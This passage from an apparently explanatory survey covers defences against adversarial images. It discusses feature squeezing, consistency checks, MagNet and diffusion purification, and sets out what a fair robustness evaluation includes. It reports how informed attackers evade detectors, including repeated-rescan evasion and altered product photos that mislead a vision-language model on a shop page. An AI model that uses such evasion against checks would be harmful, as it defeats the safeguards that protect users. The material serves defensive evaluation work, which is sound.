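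This is an improvement, but it depends on the attacker wanting one particular wrong label. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the average distortion was only 1.4, which people don't easily notice. Bahat and colleagues consider such attacks less interesting because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, but the attacks matter just as much to a user who needs the right label.

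Feature squeezing also protected much less well against informed attackers. On handwritten digits, informed attackers who could change the picture without limit succeeded 68% of the time when they would accept any wrong label and 24% of the time when they wanted the least likely one, though many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable. When Xu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, success fell to 1% or less. Varying the rounding threshold at random cut the 68% to 17%. Attackers who anticipated the randomness succeeded 47% of the time, but they distorted the digits even more. An earlier study by He and colleagues had reported 100% success against a looser version of the detector.

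In Kalita and Singh's test, the informed attacker succeeded less often when it also tried to pass the check. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and the rows differ in how much priority the attacker gave to passing the check.

| Priority on passing | Attacks that change the label | AUROC, attacked against clean | AUROC, wrong against right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Some | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
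| High | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The 0.09 overstates how badly the check failed, because 94% of those attacks did not change the label. The altered pictures were unusually stable. Among them, the check still ranked wrong predictions below right ones in 86% of pairs.

The middle row is more worrying, because most attacks succeeded there and the check separated attacked pictures from clean ones only moderately well. The 0.67 covers both failed and successful attacks, so the successful ones may have been easier to spot than it suggests. Kalita and Singh tried only one type of informed attack, on four networks, and don't claim that the check is robust. *TriScore* states that its detector doesn't withstand an attacker who knows it.

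A clerk can get a misread form past the check without knowing how it works, simply by rescanning the form when it is rejected. If the check flags a misread form 60% of the time and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of three scans passes is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. The obvious remedy is to count rejections and still send a form to a person if it passes only on the third attempt.

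Counting alarms might also expose attackers. Xu and colleagues' detectors flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier, so someone who experiments on a live service may set off several alarms. Counting alarms wouldn't expose an attacker who can experiment on a private copy of the classifier.

### What a fair test includes

Good results against unaware attackers don't carry over to informed ones because the two tests measure different things. An unaware attacker picks one of the many possible pictures that the classifier gets wrong, without trying to avoid the traces that the detector looks for. The AUROC then shows how often such pictures happen to leave a trace. An informed attacker searches for pictures that leave none, so the detector's success depends only on whether such pictures exist and how hard they are to find.

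In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors. According to Bahat and colleagues, most worked well against attackers who were unaware of the detector but failed easily against those who knew about it. *GraphRectify* (2026), which describes a detector based on a network's internal activity, therefore includes attacks on the classifier and the detector together in its final evaluation.

A fair test starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends making it specific enough for others to attack the defence under the assumptions it was designed for, including the type and size of the permitted changes. Without a limit on size, the 68% success rate against feature squeezing would be hard to interpret, because it includes digits that nobody could read.

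The best-known list of further requirements is a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Evaluators should report accuracy on unaltered pictures, use several different kinds of attack, show that attacks designed for the defence do better than general ones, and continue each attack until more effort stops helping. If an attack designed for the defence does worse than a general one, the test was probably too weak. The paper also warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist's main items for one defence.

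A test of a consistency check should also compare it with softmax confidence and the simplest alternatives at the same false-alarm rate. It should report how many attacks both change the label and pass the check, because an AUROC over all attacked pictures can mislead in either direction, as the 0.09 shows.

### Cleaning the input with a generative model

A generative model can also remove an attack by rebuilding the picture, a method called adversarial purification. In 2017 Meng and Chen proposed MagNet, a consistency check that compares the classifier's predictions before and after an autoencoder cleans the picture. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false-alarm rates. MagNet detected more of the successful attacks on digits (96% against 79%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50% against 62%). Xu and colleagues thought an attacker who knew about MagNet could easily defeat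 it.

Most recent work cleans the picture with a diffusion model, whose added noise masks the attack's changes, and takes the cleaned picture's label as the prediction. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested this on a vision-language model that had to pick a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product, with changes of up to 64/255 that were visible but left the product recognisable. The table gives the share of 60 attacked pages on which the model chose correctly.

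| Defence | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| Diffusion cleaning | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion cleaning, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

Diffusion cleaning worked far better than the simple transformations, even against informed attackers. More noise made it more robust but harmed clean pages more. With only 60 pages, the true rate behind the 57.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 70%, and a stronger attack might lower it.

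A program that estimated from each page image how much noise to add classified 56.7% of attacked pages correctly, compared with 75.0% for a program that always added the same amount. The two were equally accurate on clean pages. The attacks included smooth changes that looked like ordinary image content, so the estimate hardly rose when they were present. A detector that relies on an image looking damaged could have the same problem.

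Older robustness figures for diffusion cleaning are probably too high. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, overestimates how well the method holds up. *NADD* explains that a thorough test takes a lot of computation because a single cleaning can take several hundred steps and the evaluation has to account for all of them. Newer studies do this more completely, but their figures still measure only how well the cleaning withstood the attacks tried.
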